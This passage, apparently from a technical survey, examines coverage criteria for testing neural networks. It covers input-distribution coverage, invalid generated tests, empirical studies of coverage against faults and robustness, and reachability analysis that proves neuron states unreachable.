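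Dola and colleagues demonstrate the procedure with four dSprites tests. The detector rejects one, an all-black image. The autoencoder has ten latent dimensions, five of which are noise. Dividing each of the other five into four intervals gives 20 targets for t = 1. The three remaining tests hit 11 of them, so coverage is 55%. Two more latent vectors hit the other nine, and the decoder turns these vectors into images the tester can add to the suite.

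In an evaluation on three datasets, Dola and colleagues found that test suites with higher IDC contained more tests that revealed faults. IDC was also more sensitive to differences between test generators than several neuron-based criteria were.

### How the targets depend on the autoencoder

Under IDC, a combination is infeasible if its cell lies entirely outside the shell. This means the combination is too improbable to count by a standard the tester sets, which is a weaker claim than saying it is unreachable. For example, with five dimensions of 20 intervals each, the cell made up of the highest interval in every dimension has its nearest point 3.68 from the centre. The cell is infeasible if the shell contains 95% of the distribution, because that shell ends at about 3.5. If the shell contains 99.99%, it ends at 5.22 and the same cell becomes a target.

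The opposite error is to list targets that no test can hit. For a dataset of clothing images, one autoencoder placed nearly all the images in the middle of its second dimension. Dola and colleagues kept that dimension because it varied slightly more than their cutoff for noise, so nine of its 20 intervals are impossible to cover and no test suite can reach 100%. This limit comes from the autoencoder and not from the network under test.

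Dola and colleagues report that the choice of autoencoder makes little difference to how well IDC detects variety. But IDC's targets come from the autoencoder, whose dimensions need not match anything a person would recognize. If the autoencoder loses a small detail, such as a sticker on a road sign, images with and without the sticker fall into the same cell, even though the sticker might change the output of the network under test.

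Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) reversed the process to generate tests. Their tool, CIT4DNN, chooses combinations in the latent space and decodes them into images, and it can restrict the choice to rare regions. Dola, in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, reports that it achieves 100% test adequacy. A tool should score well on the list of targets it builds its tests from, so the figure mostly confirms that the generator works and is not evidence that the list is complete.

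### How generators inflate coverage with invalid images

A valid input is one that is meaningful for the task. Programs that search for high neuron coverage don't inherently favor valid inputs, because noise can activate a neuron just as an image of a digit can.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, measured how often this happens. They ran three generators on eight networks, four for handwritten digits and four for photographs of house numbers. The generators were DeepXplore, DLFuzz (which also follows gradients but needs only one network) and DeepConcolic (which solves for inputs that activate chosen neurons). They trained a variational autoencoder on each dataset and used it to calculate how probable each generated image was. They set the probability cutoff to separate real digits from images of other things, such as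 clothing.

By this standard, an average of 42% of the generated tests were invalid, but the rate varied widely with the method. Over 90% of DeepXplore's tests were invalid when it covered part of a handwritten digit with a rectangle, but fewer than 1% were when it added small black patches. All of DeepConcolic's tests were invalid.

In 72% of the comparisons, across four neuron-based criteria, the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid tests from the same generator. A developer therefore can't tell from a coverage score whether the tests that produced it were valid. In one case, 100 valid DeepXplore tests covered 69.2% of LeNet-1's 52 neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 80.8%. Another 100 valid tests might also have raised coverage, so the six extra neurons don't necessarily respond only to invalid images.

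Dola and colleagues then added the autoencoder's probability estimate to DeepXplore's search to steer it towards realistic images. From 200 seeds, the modified tool produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for the digit networks, with at least as much neuron coverage. The average time to find a valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. However, the same autoencoder was used to guide the search and to check the results, so any invalid image it misclassified as valid would count as a success.

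Such mistakes are possible, since the autoencoder misjudged up to about 6% of images in the real datasets used to set the cutoff. The problem can be worse with other datasets. Dola and colleagues note that an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, can rate photographs of house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 images. They chose their datasets partly to avoid this problem.

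Vincenzo Riccio and Paolo Tonella (2023) compared automated validators with human judges. The two usually agreed, but the automated validators had more difficulty with visually complex images. Riccio and Tonella also found that a generated image could be valid but no longer match its expected label. If a generator alters a 3 until it looks like an 8, the image is still a valid digit, but a network that classifies it as an 8 has not made a mistake.

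### Invalid, unfamiliar and unreachable inputs

An automated validator measures whether an input resembles the training data, not whether it is meaningful. If every training image shows a road in summer, a photograph of the same road under snow is *out of distribution*, but it is a valid input and an important test. *TEASMA* (2023) and IDC's designers both note that IDC works only for inputs that resemble the training data. IDC would therefore discard the snowy road if its detector worked as intended. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* recommends against discarding such inputs, because conditions in use may differ from those in training, and adequate testing may need some out-of-distribution inputs.

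An input can be invalid without being unreachable. A conventional program often begins by checking its input and sends anything invalid to separate error-handling code, so invalid tests cover only that code and the checks. A neural network usually has no such check, so it processes noise with the same neurons it uses for digits. The five-neuron network is meant for inputs from 0 to 1, but it returns 204.1 for an input of 3.

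A broken sensor might supply that 3, and an attacker might supply it on purpose. If the surrounding software rejects everything above 1, the tester can leave such inputs out of the declared domain. If nothing rejects them, they belong in it, even though they mean nothing for the task. The decision also changes which neurons a test can reach, h4 among them. (Whether a continuous input space contains inputs that are unreachable in principle is a separate question.)

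It therefore makes sense to report coverage of valid inputs separately from coverage of invalid ones. Valid and invalid inputs also need different test oracles. The right answer for a photograph of a digit is that digit, but the right response to noise may be to raise an alarm. A network that can only answer with a digit from 0 to 9 cannot do that.

### Coverage of outputs

A tester can also divide up the outputs. The simplest division has one target per class, so a suite for a digit classifier needs at least one test for each of the ten digits. The tester must specify whether a test covers the class that the image shows or the class that the network predicts. A photograph of a dog that the network classifies as a cat covers "dog" by the first rule and "cat" by the second.

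A stricter list includes tests near the *decision boundaries*, where a small change to the input switches the network's answer from one class to another. Ten classes form 45 pairs, but some pairs may share no boundary in the declared domain, which would make their targets unreachable. For networks that find several objects in one image, the targets can be combinations of labels. Twenty labels form 190 pairs, and some, such as a boat and a traffic light, may be rare but possible. T-way coverage can also combine inputs with outputs, for example by requiring a pedestrian in every kind of weather.

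For a network that outputs a number, the tester can divide the range of possible outputs into intervals. In the five-neuron network, one interval could be "y above 1", which the specification forbids. The tests 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 don't hit it, but a test at 1 does and exposes the fault. The tester wants a forbidden interval to be unreachable, so leaving it uncovered would be good news if someone could prove that no input hits it.

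## Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Coverage is a useful measure of testing only if suites with higher coverage are also better in some other way, such as exposing more faults or containing more varied inputs. Many researchers have also examined whether coverage correlates with *robustness*, a network's ability to give the same answer when its input changes slightly. Since 2019, they have mostly found weak or inconsistent relationships, although a few coverage measures do reflect differences between suites that matter to testers.

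### The effect of suite size

Large suites tend to have higher coverage and to find more faults simply because they contain more tests. This can make coverage look more informative than it is. The five-neuron network takes inputs from 0 to 1 and gives a wrong output only above about 0.99901. Suppose a tester draws inputs at random and measures how many of ten equal sections of h1's range they hit:

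| Random tests | Average coverage | Chance of exposing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 0.99% |
| 30 | 96% | 2.9% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 9.4% |

Coverage and fault detection rise together in this table, but higher coverage does not improve detection when the number of tests is fixed. A suite of ten tests that covers all ten sections has exactly one test between 0.9 and 1, and that test has a 0.99% chance of exposing the fault. Ten random tests together have the same chance, though they cover only 65% of the sections on average.

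Ordinary software has a similar problem, which Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes reported in a 2014 paper, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their own doubts in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). A weak correlation would therefore not make neuron coverage worse than the code coverage it imitates, but it would remove a common reason for using neuron coverage.

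### The early studies, 2019 to 2022

In 2019, Zenan Li and colleagues published an early critique, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. Guo and colleagues summarize it as arguing that tests generated for high coverage find errors largely because the generators look for adversarial inputs, not because of the coverage. DeepXplore's results fit this explanation, since its search found more disagreements when it wasn't also trying to increase coverage. On natural inputs, Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and the share of inputs a network misclassified.

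Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, studied 100 image classifiers. They trained 14 networks on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on the adversarial images from each method. They measured robustness with the CLEVER score, which estimates how far an input can change before the network's answer might change, and the Lipschitz constant, which limits how strongly a change in the input can affect the output.

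To compare coverage with robustness, they used a rank correlation called Kendall's τ. If no two networks tie, it is

τ = (pairs of networks ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, τ was between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.2, the rankings agree on 40% of pairs and disagree on 60%, so networks with higher neuron coverage tended to be slightly less robust. The only positive relationship with robustness was a weak one between strong neuron activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. Retraining on adversarial images did not improve robustness more when those images had added more coverage.

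Dong and colleagues measured coverage with the same standard test images for every network. Their main result therefore compares networks, and doesn't show whether a suite with higher coverage is a better test of any one network. The two questions can have different answers. Changing the weight of 100 in the five-neuron network to 0 repairs the fault without changing any neuron's activation, so every suite's neuron coverage stays the same.

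Dong and colleagues tentatively explain the retraining result by comparing retraining with debugging. When a test reveals a bug in ordinary software, a programmer can fix that bug, but retraining adjusts the whole network, which may end up rather different from the one that was tested.

### Raising neuron coverage directly

Harel-Canada and colleagues deliberately raised neuron coverage while keeping the suite size fixed. Each suite began with 100 images, divided equally among the classes. They altered the images with one of two standard adversarial attacks and added a reward for spreading activation more evenly across a layer's neurons. Varying the strength of the reward gave them 2,095 suites for six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car.

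They compared neuron coverage with three properties of each suite. The number of defects was the share of altered images that the network got wrong. They judged naturalness with two common measures of image realism. Output balance was a measure of how evenly the network's answers were distributed among the classes:

balance = −(sum of p_c × log p_c over all classes c) / log(number of classes)

Here p_c is the share of answers that name class c. With ten classes, the balance is 1 if the network gives every answer equally often and 0 if it always gives the same one. If half the answers are "3" and half are "8", the balance is 0.30.

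For each property, Harel-Canada and colleagues calculated 64 correlations with neuron coverage, using different networks, attacks and activation thresholds. They counted a correlation as strong if it was at least 0.7:

| Property | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output balance | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

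On average, 65% of the altered images caused errors when the search had no reward for coverage. This fell to 53% with the weakest reward and 35% with the strongest. The answers also became less balanced in some cases, because certain classes produce higher neuron coverage and the search pushed images towards them.

The experiment is good evidence against using neuron coverage as the goal of a search. It is weaker evidence that high coverage is itself harmful, because giving an attack a second goal often makes it worse at the first. Most of the 33 negative correlations between coverage and defects were also weak, between 0 and −0.3. For one ten-layer digit classifier, the correlation was 0.76 with one attack and −0.16 with the other at the same threshold, so a tester could not have predicted whether higher coverage would go with more defects or fewer.

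### Retraining on tests that raise coverage

Shenao Yan and colleagues (2020) asked whether developers could improve a network by retraining it on tests that raise its coverage. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the study with a larger network and an additional set of satellite images. The original procedure was as follows:

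1. The researchers divided the training images into groups.
2. They used the fuzzer DeepHunter to alter the images in each group at random, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them.
3. If the network misclassified an altered image and the image raised coverage, they added it to the training data.
4. They retrained the network on each of the resulting datasets and measured its quality, mainly by its behaviour on adversarial images.

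In both studies, none of the quality measures improved steadily as coverage rose. Steady improvement is a strict standard, since a measure can improve overall and still fail it because of one dip.

Yang and colleagues tested this more directly by retraining networks on two kinds of misclassified images, those that had raised coverage and those that had not. They found no statistically significant difference on any of eleven measures of quality, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. The test may have missed a small benefit, but it gives developers no reason to prefer the images that raise coverage.

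They also compared DeepHunter with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes an image's pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. PGD and a simpler gradient attack caused significantly more errors than DeepHunter, as expected, because these attacks search for errors directly while DeepHunter alters images at random. But retraining on images from the gradient attacks did not fix the errors that DeepHunter found, and vice versa.

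Yan and colleagues had attributed this to DeepHunter's ability to rotate and blur images, which the gradient attacks cannot do. Yang and colleagues tested the explanation by restricting DeepHunter to changes in brightness, contrast and individual pixels. Retraining on the gradient attacks' images was no more effective against the errors this restricted version found. The two kinds of tool therefore seem to find different weaknesses, so a developer could have reason to use both. It is unclear whether coverage guidance explains the difference, because DeepHunter was not compared with the same random changes made without it.

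### Changing the contents of a suite but not its size

Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, compared test suites of the same size but with different contents. They tested digit classifiers using six coverage criteria, some with several settings, which gave 14 measures. In one experiment, they trained a network to answer "7" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of an image. This imitates an attacker who plants a hidden trigger in the training data.

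| Change to the suite | Tests in each suite | Measures that rose |
|---|---|---|
| From one digit class to all ten | 800 | 11 of 14 |
| From no adversarial images to 10% | 1,000 | 10 of 14 |
| From no images with the trigger to 10% | 1,000 | 5 of 14 |

Five measures rose in all three experiments: k-multisection coverage with 10 and with 1,000 sections, neuron boundary coverage, strong neuron activation coverage, and top-k coverage with k = 1,000. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 did not change in any experiment. Sign-sign coverage stayed at 0% when the number of classes rose and when images with the trigger were added.

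These results favour coverage more than the earlier ones did, at least for the finer measures. But Usman and colleagues scaled each measure's changes by that measure's own range, so their main comparison shows only the direction of the changes. A measure that rose by a tenth of a percentage point could look as responsive as one that rose by twenty points.

Other studies of equal-sized suites differ on which measures work. Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Ming Yan and colleagues in which surprise coverage rose with the proportion of adversarial images, while measures based on single neurons' outputs did not. Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rose with the number of classes, while surprise coverage and boundary coverage hardly changed. Also in 2024, Zhiyu Wang and colleagues found that surprise coverage was a better guide to errors on natural images than neuron-based measures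 were. Their results suggest that the earlier criteria are poor at detecting both errors and variety.

Usman and colleagues found that k-multisection coverage rose with adversarial images, but Ming Yan and colleagues found that it did not. Before relying on a coverage measure, a tester would therefore need to check how it behaves on the network being tested.

### Newer evidence on robustness and metamorphic tests

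DeepXplore's designers suggested that adversarial attacks exploit parts of a network that training left unused. If so, training a network to use a wider range of each neuron's activations should make it more robust. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, a French preprint from July of that year, tested this with a coverage measure of their own. It is highest when a neuron's activations are spread evenly over its range. The table shows the accuracy of their networks on images altered by PGD:

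| Training method | House numbers | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24% | 7% | 13% |
| Ordinary, with a reward for coverage | 47% | 18% | 28% |
| On images altered by PGD | 88% | 91% | 71% |
| On images altered by PGD with a reward for coverage | 65% | 54% | 34% |

Training for coverage helped somewhat against PGD, but training on images generated by the attack helped much more, and adding a coverage goal to that training made it less effective. Adding a coverage goal to the attack also weakened it. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 79% accurate when PGD was modified to raise coverage as well as cause errors, compared with 13% against plain PGD. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network is most vulnerable in its unused activations.

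Piat and colleagues conclude that there is no clear link between coverage and either robustness or the success of attacks. The table supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because training with coverage did better than ordinary training against plain PGD. The experiment also used coverage in training, so it doesn't directly show how well coverage measures a test suite.

Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics*, object that earlier studies of these measures all assumed a test oracle, which testers often lack. They use *metamorphic testing*, which relies on rules about how a change to an input should affect the output. For example, making a photograph of a cat slightly darker should not change the label.

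Some coverage measures correlated with how often networks broke such rules, which Zhou and colleagues count in the measures' favour. But according to Guo and colleagues, the correlations varied with the size of the test set, the rule and the dataset. A measure that is a useful guide for a rule about brightness may therefore fail for one about rotation, even on the same network.

### What counts as a fault

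A fault in ordinary software is usually a particular mistake in the code, and one mistake can make many tests fail. Studies of neural networks generally count misclassified inputs instead. Harel-Canada and colleagues, for example, treat an attack's success rate as its defect detection rate. A thousand misclassified images then count as a thousand successes, even if one weakness explains them all. Guo and colleagues report a 2024 study by Yuan, Wang and Su in which test generators tended to produce redundant errors from a limited set of transformations. A tool can therefore reach a high error count by finding the same problem repeatedly.

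Adversarial examples are convenient because researchers can make them in large numbers and usually know the correct label from the original image. They also expose real weaknesses, especially in systems that face attackers. But they may not resemble the errors that a network makes on ordinary inputs, such as a blurred road sign or an unusual handwritten 4. A measure may rise when a suite contains adversarial images because the attack produced unusual activations, without being any better at revealing other faults. Kim and colleagues made a related objection in their 2026 critique of NLC.

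The same problem limits the negative results, since coverage that does not track adversarial errors might still track natural ones. But neuron-based measures also did poorly on natural errors in separate studies by Li and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. Rejecting adversarial examples as a standard therefore does not justify these measures, though it weakens the case against surprise coverage.

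Gunel Jahangirova and Paolo Tonella (2020) tried another standard by measuring how many mutants, or deliberately faulty networks, each suite detected. This score responded more to the proportion of errors in a suite than neuron coverage or surprise did, but it depends on the artificial faults resembling real ones. Counting the classes in a suite is simpler, but a suite of handwritten digits can contain all ten and still have no slanted handwriting.

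Guo and colleagues count 19 empirical studies by May 2025 and find no consensus on how to evaluate coverage criteria, so it is difficult to say that coverage has failed in general. But the evidence for and against it is not equally strong. Neuron coverage in particular has done badly by several standards, including natural errors, robustness and the benefits of retraining. Anyone who uses it as a measure of quality should be able to say which quality it measures.

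### Coverage as a way to find gaps

Defenders of coverage can reply that its purpose is to reveal what a test suite has left out, not to predict how many failures the suite will find. On this view, testers can use low coverage to decide where to look next, and a weak correlation between coverage and errors is no objection. Even Harel-Canada and colleagues write that they do not claim neuron coverage is useless. They warn against making it the objective when generating tests.

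In one example from Usman and colleagues, a network estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line of a runway. Its 7,386 test images turned on only 68% of its neurons, while the standard test sets for four image classifiers turned on between 91% and 100%. They take this low coverage, which the network's accuracy could not have revealed, as a sign that the test images may be inadequate and that the measured accuracy therefore deserves less trust.

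The reply is reasonable, but a coverage gap is useful to a tester only if some input can fill it. The remaining 32% of neurons might activate on runway scenes missing from the test set, or they might never activate on any runway image. Usman and colleagues note the same ambiguity in another network, where one neuron stayed off in every test. They write that either the network does not need the neuron, and developers can remove it, or the tests have not exercised it properly. Removing it is safe only in the first case, because removing an untested neuron may change the network's answers on inputs that nobody has tried.

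Defenders can also argue, with some justification, that most of the negative studies examined the earliest and crudest measures. Surprise coverage has done better with errors, and NLC did well as a guide for fuzzing. These results support those two measures but not neuron coverage, which remains the best known.

### Which uses the evidence supports

Coverage can help a tester compare two suites of the same size on the same network if the measure is one of the finer ones and has responded to relevant differences on similar networks. Its main advantage is that it doesn't require labels. If labels are available, counting the classes or errors directly is simpler. Dong and colleagues found that most of the measures rise and fall together, so high scores on several of them are less reassuring than they appear.

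Coverage is a poor basis for choosing between networks. Usman and colleagues suggest favouring the network that scores high on most coverage measures, but Dong and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that network to be more robust.

The evidence that coverage helps guide test generation varies by measure. Neuron coverage performed poorly as a search objective, and gradient attacks find more errors when the only goal is to find as many as possible. A fuzzer guided by NLC found far more errors than one making unguided random changes. Guo and colleagues think the effect of coverage guidance has not been explored enough. A team can measure the effect in its own coverage-guided tool by running it for the same amount of time with and without the guidance.

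When labelling is expensive, testers want to label the inputs most likely to reveal errors. Guo and colleagues describe two comparisons, by Wei Ma and colleagues in 2021 and by Weiss and Tonella in 2022, in which measures of the network's uncertainty generally did better than coverage. In 2024, Wang and colleagues found an exception in which distance-based surprise coverage ranked error-revealing inputs higher than uncertainty did. Uncertainty is the better default, but surprise coverage is also worth trying.

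Using coverage to decide which tests to discard is riskier. On LeNet-5, 10% of the test images were enough to reach the highest values of neuron coverage and top-k coverage. A tester who kept only those images would lose the others, which Usman and colleagues consider useful because they exercise different ranges of the neurons' activations.

Using coverage to decide when to stop testing has the least support. None of these studies identifies a level of coverage above which few faults remain, and a search can still find errors after neuron coverage reaches its maximum. Low coverage may be a good reason to continue testing, but only if the uncovered targets are reachable.

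## Proving that a neuron state cannot occur

A tester can sometimes calculate whether a neuron can turn on, instead of testing for it. The calculation has to cover every input in the declared domain. A chip tool can check a circuit's finitely many states, but there are infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1, so tools for neural networks analyze whole ranges of inputs at once. Researchers call this *reachability analysis*, which means computing or bounding the states and outputs a system can produce over its declared domain.

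In the five-neuron network, the tests at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 left h3, h4 and g undecided. The neurons are:

```
h1 = relu(x)
h2 = relu(x - 0.5)
h3 = relu(x - 0.999)
h4 = relu(x - 2)
g  = relu(h2 - h1)
```

### Bounds and case splits

The cheapest method is to calculate *interval bounds*, the lowest and highest values that each neuron could receive, one layer at a time. For x between 0 and 1, they are:

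| Neuron | Sum it receives | Range of the sum | Can it turn on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| h2 | x − 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | Yes |
| h3 | x − 0.999 | −0.999 to 0.001 | Yes |
| h4 | x − 2 | −2 to −1 | No |
| g | h2 − h1 | −1 to 0.5 | Undecided |

The sum that h4 receives is never above −1, so h4 is unreachable on this domain. If the domain ran from 0 to 3, the sum would range from −2 to 1, and the input 3 would turn h4 on.

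When each input has its own fixed range, interval bounds show whether any first-layer neuron can turn on, because some input always reaches the upper bound on the neuron's sum. For h3, that input is 1. A tester who draws 1,000 inputs uniformly from the domain has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.37, of never turning on h3.

The upper bound of 0.5 for g combines the highest value of h2, at x = 1, with the lowest value of h1, at x = 0. No single input produces both values, but interval bounds don't account for h1 and h2 depending on the same x, so they leave g undecided.

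Splitting the domain at 0.5 is enough to decide whether g can turn on. Below 0.5, h2 is 0 and h1 is at least 0, so h2 − h1 is never above 0. From 0.5 to 1, h2 is at most 0.5 and h1 is at least 0.5, so h2 − h1 is again never above 0. Therefore g never turns on.

*Linear bounds* preserve more of the connection between neurons by expressing each activation in terms of x. Suppose a ReLU receives a sum z that ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. Its activation never rises above the straight line between the two ends of its graph:

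relu(z) ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l)

This gives h2 ≤ 0.5x. Since h1 is exactly x on this domain, g receives at most 0.5x − x = −0.5x, which is never above 0. The tool has proved g's active state unreachable without splitting the domain.

Linear bounds are less successful if x can range from −1 to 1. The formula then gives h2 ≤ 0.25(x + 1). Because h1 can now be on or off, the tool also needs a line that h1 never falls below. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 works. The upper bound on the sum that g receives is 0.5 with α = 0 and 1 with α = 1. The best choice, α = 0.25, still gives an upper bound of 0.25, so g remains undecided.

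A tool can then split the domain and calculate new bounds for each part. Here it can split at 0. Below 0, h1 and h2 are both off and g receives exactly 0, while above 0 the earlier proof applies. The tool keeps splitting the undecided parts until it has proved that the neuron stays off in all of them or found an input that turns it on. This procedure is called *branch and bound*.

### Recalculating the coverage

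The tests at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.999005 covered three of the five neurons, or 60%. Because h4 and g have been proved unreachable, the tester can exclude them from the count, as chip designers do with unreachable targets. The same tests then cover all three remaining neurons, or 100%.

The tests still miss the fault, which begins just above 0.999005. The recalculated figure shows that no further test can turn on another neuron, but neurons already covered can still produce faulty results on other inputs.

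Excluding h4 and g is more helpful with the earlier suite of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The suite's coverage rises from 40% to 67%, and the only missing target is h3, the neuron that causes the fault. The tester no longer wastes time looking for inputs that activate h4 or g.

The proofs also show that developers can delete h4 and g without changing any output on the declared domain. Outside the domain, deleting h4 changes some outputs. At x = 3, it lowers the output from 204.1 to 203.1.

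### Solving for one activation pattern

The linear programming that produced tests for sign-sign coverage can also search for an input that turns on a single neuron, once the tester fixes the states of the neurons before it. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, use this to generate tests. *Concolic* testing alternates between running a system on concrete inputs and analysing it symbolically, with equations. Their tool, DeepConcolic, increases neuron coverage as follows:

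1. It runs the existing tests and looks for the inactive neuron that comes closest to turning on. It rescales the sums first, because some layers produce larger numbers than others.
2. It takes the activation pattern of the test that came closest and changes the target neuron from off to on. All neurons in earlier layers keep their states.
3. It uses linear programming to find the input closest to the original test that produces the new pattern.
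4. If it finds one that is close enough to a known image to count as valid, it adds it to the suite. Otherwise it tries again, and if it exceeds its computing budget, it records the target as failed.

A target may be reachable even if the search for it fails. Sun and colleagues point out that several patterns may activate the same neuron, but the linear program must be given one of them in advance.

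Suppose the five-neuron network had another second-layer neuron, k = relu(h2 − 0.2), which turns on when x is above 0.7. Starting from the test input x = 0.3, the tool keeps h2 off, so k's input is −0.2 for every x and the linear program has no solution. This shows only that k cannot turn on while h2 is off. Starting from x = 0.6, the tool keeps h2 on and finds an input just above 0.7 that turns k on.

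A first-layer neuron has no earlier neurons to hold fixed, so if the linear program covers the whole declared domain and has no solution, the neuron is unreachable. Turning on h4, for example, would require x to be both above 2 and at most 1.

Searching for the closest input also makes it easier to reach a neuron without exposing its fault. If the tester requires h3 to receive at least 0.000005 and starts from 0.7, the solver returns 0.999005, the closest input that qualifies. This is slightly below the inputs that produce a wrong output.

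In an experiment on CIFAR-10, DeepConcolic's linear programs activated 85.0% of the neurons on average, and another search method in the same tool activated 98.6%. At least nine tenths of the neurons that the linear programs missed were therefore reachable with images from the other method. The two methods limit changes to an image differently, so they may not have searched exactly the same images. The experiment doesn't show how many neurons the linear programs missed because they fix the activation pattern.

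Random search can also miss possible behaviour by a wide margin. Sun and colleagues looked for pairs of similar images for which the difference between a network's outputs, divided by the difference between the images, is large. For one handwritten digit, the largest ratio among a million random pairs was 3.23, but their directed search found 10.38.

### Complete solvers

To decide g with linear programs, a tester could try every on/off pattern of the first layer. Four neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns on paper, but only five occur anywhere on the real line:

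| Inputs | First-layer neurons that are on | Sum received by g |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | None | 0 |
| 0 < x ≤ 0.5 | h1 | −x |
| 0.5 < x ≤ 0.999 | h1, h2 | −0.5 |
| 0.999 < x ≤ 2 | h1, h2, h3 | −0.5 |
| x > 2 | h1, h2, h3, h4 | −0.5 |

The sum is never above 0, so g is unreachable for every real number x. Widening the domain would make h4 reachable but not g.

Trying every pattern is impractical for larger networks, since 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. A *complete* solver can skip most of them. Given enough time and memory, it finds either an input that produces the target state or a proof that there is none. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that use several approaches, often in combination.

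SMT (*satisfiability modulo theories*) solvers treat the state of each neuron as a yes/no variable and check combinations of states against the network's equations. Suppose the solver tries h2 on and h1 off. This requires x to be above 0.5 and no greater than 0, which is impossible. The solver records a rule against this combination, which eliminates four of the 16 patterns. Similar rules against "h3 on, h2 off" and "h4 on, h3 off" leave only the five patterns in the table. NeuralSAT, one of the competition's tools, learns from contradictions in this way.

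*Mixed-integer programming* describes the whole network with linear constraints, but requires some variables to be whole numbers. For h2 on the domain from 0 to 1, it uses a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with these constraints:

- h2 ≥ 0
- h2 ≥ x − 0.5
- h2 ≤ 0.5a
- h2 ≤ x − 0.5a

If a is 0, the constraints force h2 to be 0 and x to be at most 0.5. If a is 1, they force h2 to equal x − 0.5. The solver then maximizes h2 − h1 and finds a maximum of 0, at x = 0, so g cannot turn on. Tight bounds make the problem smaller because they can show that a neuron is always on or always off, and such a neuron needs no whole-number variable.

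Branch and bound can split the possible states of neurons as well as the input domain. The tool PyRAT splits the inputs on small problems. On larger ReLU networks, it splits neurons, with one case where a neuron is on and another where it is off. An image has thousands of pixels, and splitting the range of each one would quickly produce too many cases.

A complete solver can also check the specification directly. When checking whether y can exceed 1, it would find an input such as x = 1 and expose the fault without any coverage target. This requires a specification that engineers can write as a formula. Nobody has a formula for "this image shows a pedestrian", but a tester doesn't need one to ask whether a neuron can turn on.

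### How many activation patterns can occur

In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) call the set of inputs that produce the same activation pattern an *activation region*. When the network takes a single number as input, each first-layer neuron switches at one point, so the four neurons h1 to h4 divide the line into five regions.

With two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches along a straight line across the plane. With n inputs, it switches along a *hyperplane*, the equivalent of a line or plane in n dimensions. If m neurons have hyperplanes in general position, meaning without coincidences such as two being parallel, the number of regions is

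C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + ... + C(m, n)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m neurons. For one layer, this gives:

| Inputs | Regions with 4 neurons | Regions with 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 101 |
| 2 | 11 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 15 | 166,751 |
| 4 | 16 | 4,087,976 |
| 100 | 16 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

These counts are for inputs that can take any real value. A bounded domain can contain fewer regions but not more. When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, every pattern occurs somewhere, as in the last row.

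In deeper networks, the boundaries can bend where they cross those of earlier neurons, and the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average is much smaller for networks with random weights. If a network has N neurons and n inputs, with N at least as large as n, the expected number of regions per unit of volume in a sufficiently large cube is at most

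(T × N)ⁿ / n!

The constant T depends on how the weights are distributed and on how strongly the neurons respond to changes in the input. The number of layers does not appear in the formula. The theorem covers trained networks only if certain conditions still hold after training. The paper gives experimental evidence that they do, but does not prove it.

For those experiments, Hanin and Rolnick trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and counted the regions in a two-dimensional plane through the space of images. The count started at about N²/2, where N is the number of neurons. For a network with three layers of 20 neurons, this is 1,800 regions, compared with about 10¹⁸ conceivable activation patterns. The count fell slightly during training and then recovered, but never grew exponentially. It also stayed close to its initial level when they trained networks to memorize random data,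 a task on which more regions would have helped.

The experiments used two-dimensional slices, whereas a digit image has 784 pixels, so they don't show that such a network can produce only a few thousand patterns over all possible images. The theorem doesn't rule out any patterns either, because its limit for 60 neurons and 784 inputs is 2⁶⁰ regions per unit of volume.

### What this means for combination criteria

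When a network has few inputs, a criterion that counts every on/off pattern may be nearly impossible to satisfy. On the domain from 0 to 1, the first layer of the five-neuron network can produce only four of its 16 patterns. A suite that produces all four patterns gets 25%, the highest possible score. With two inputs and a first layer of 100 neurons, even a suite that produced all 5,051 possible patterns would score practically 0%.

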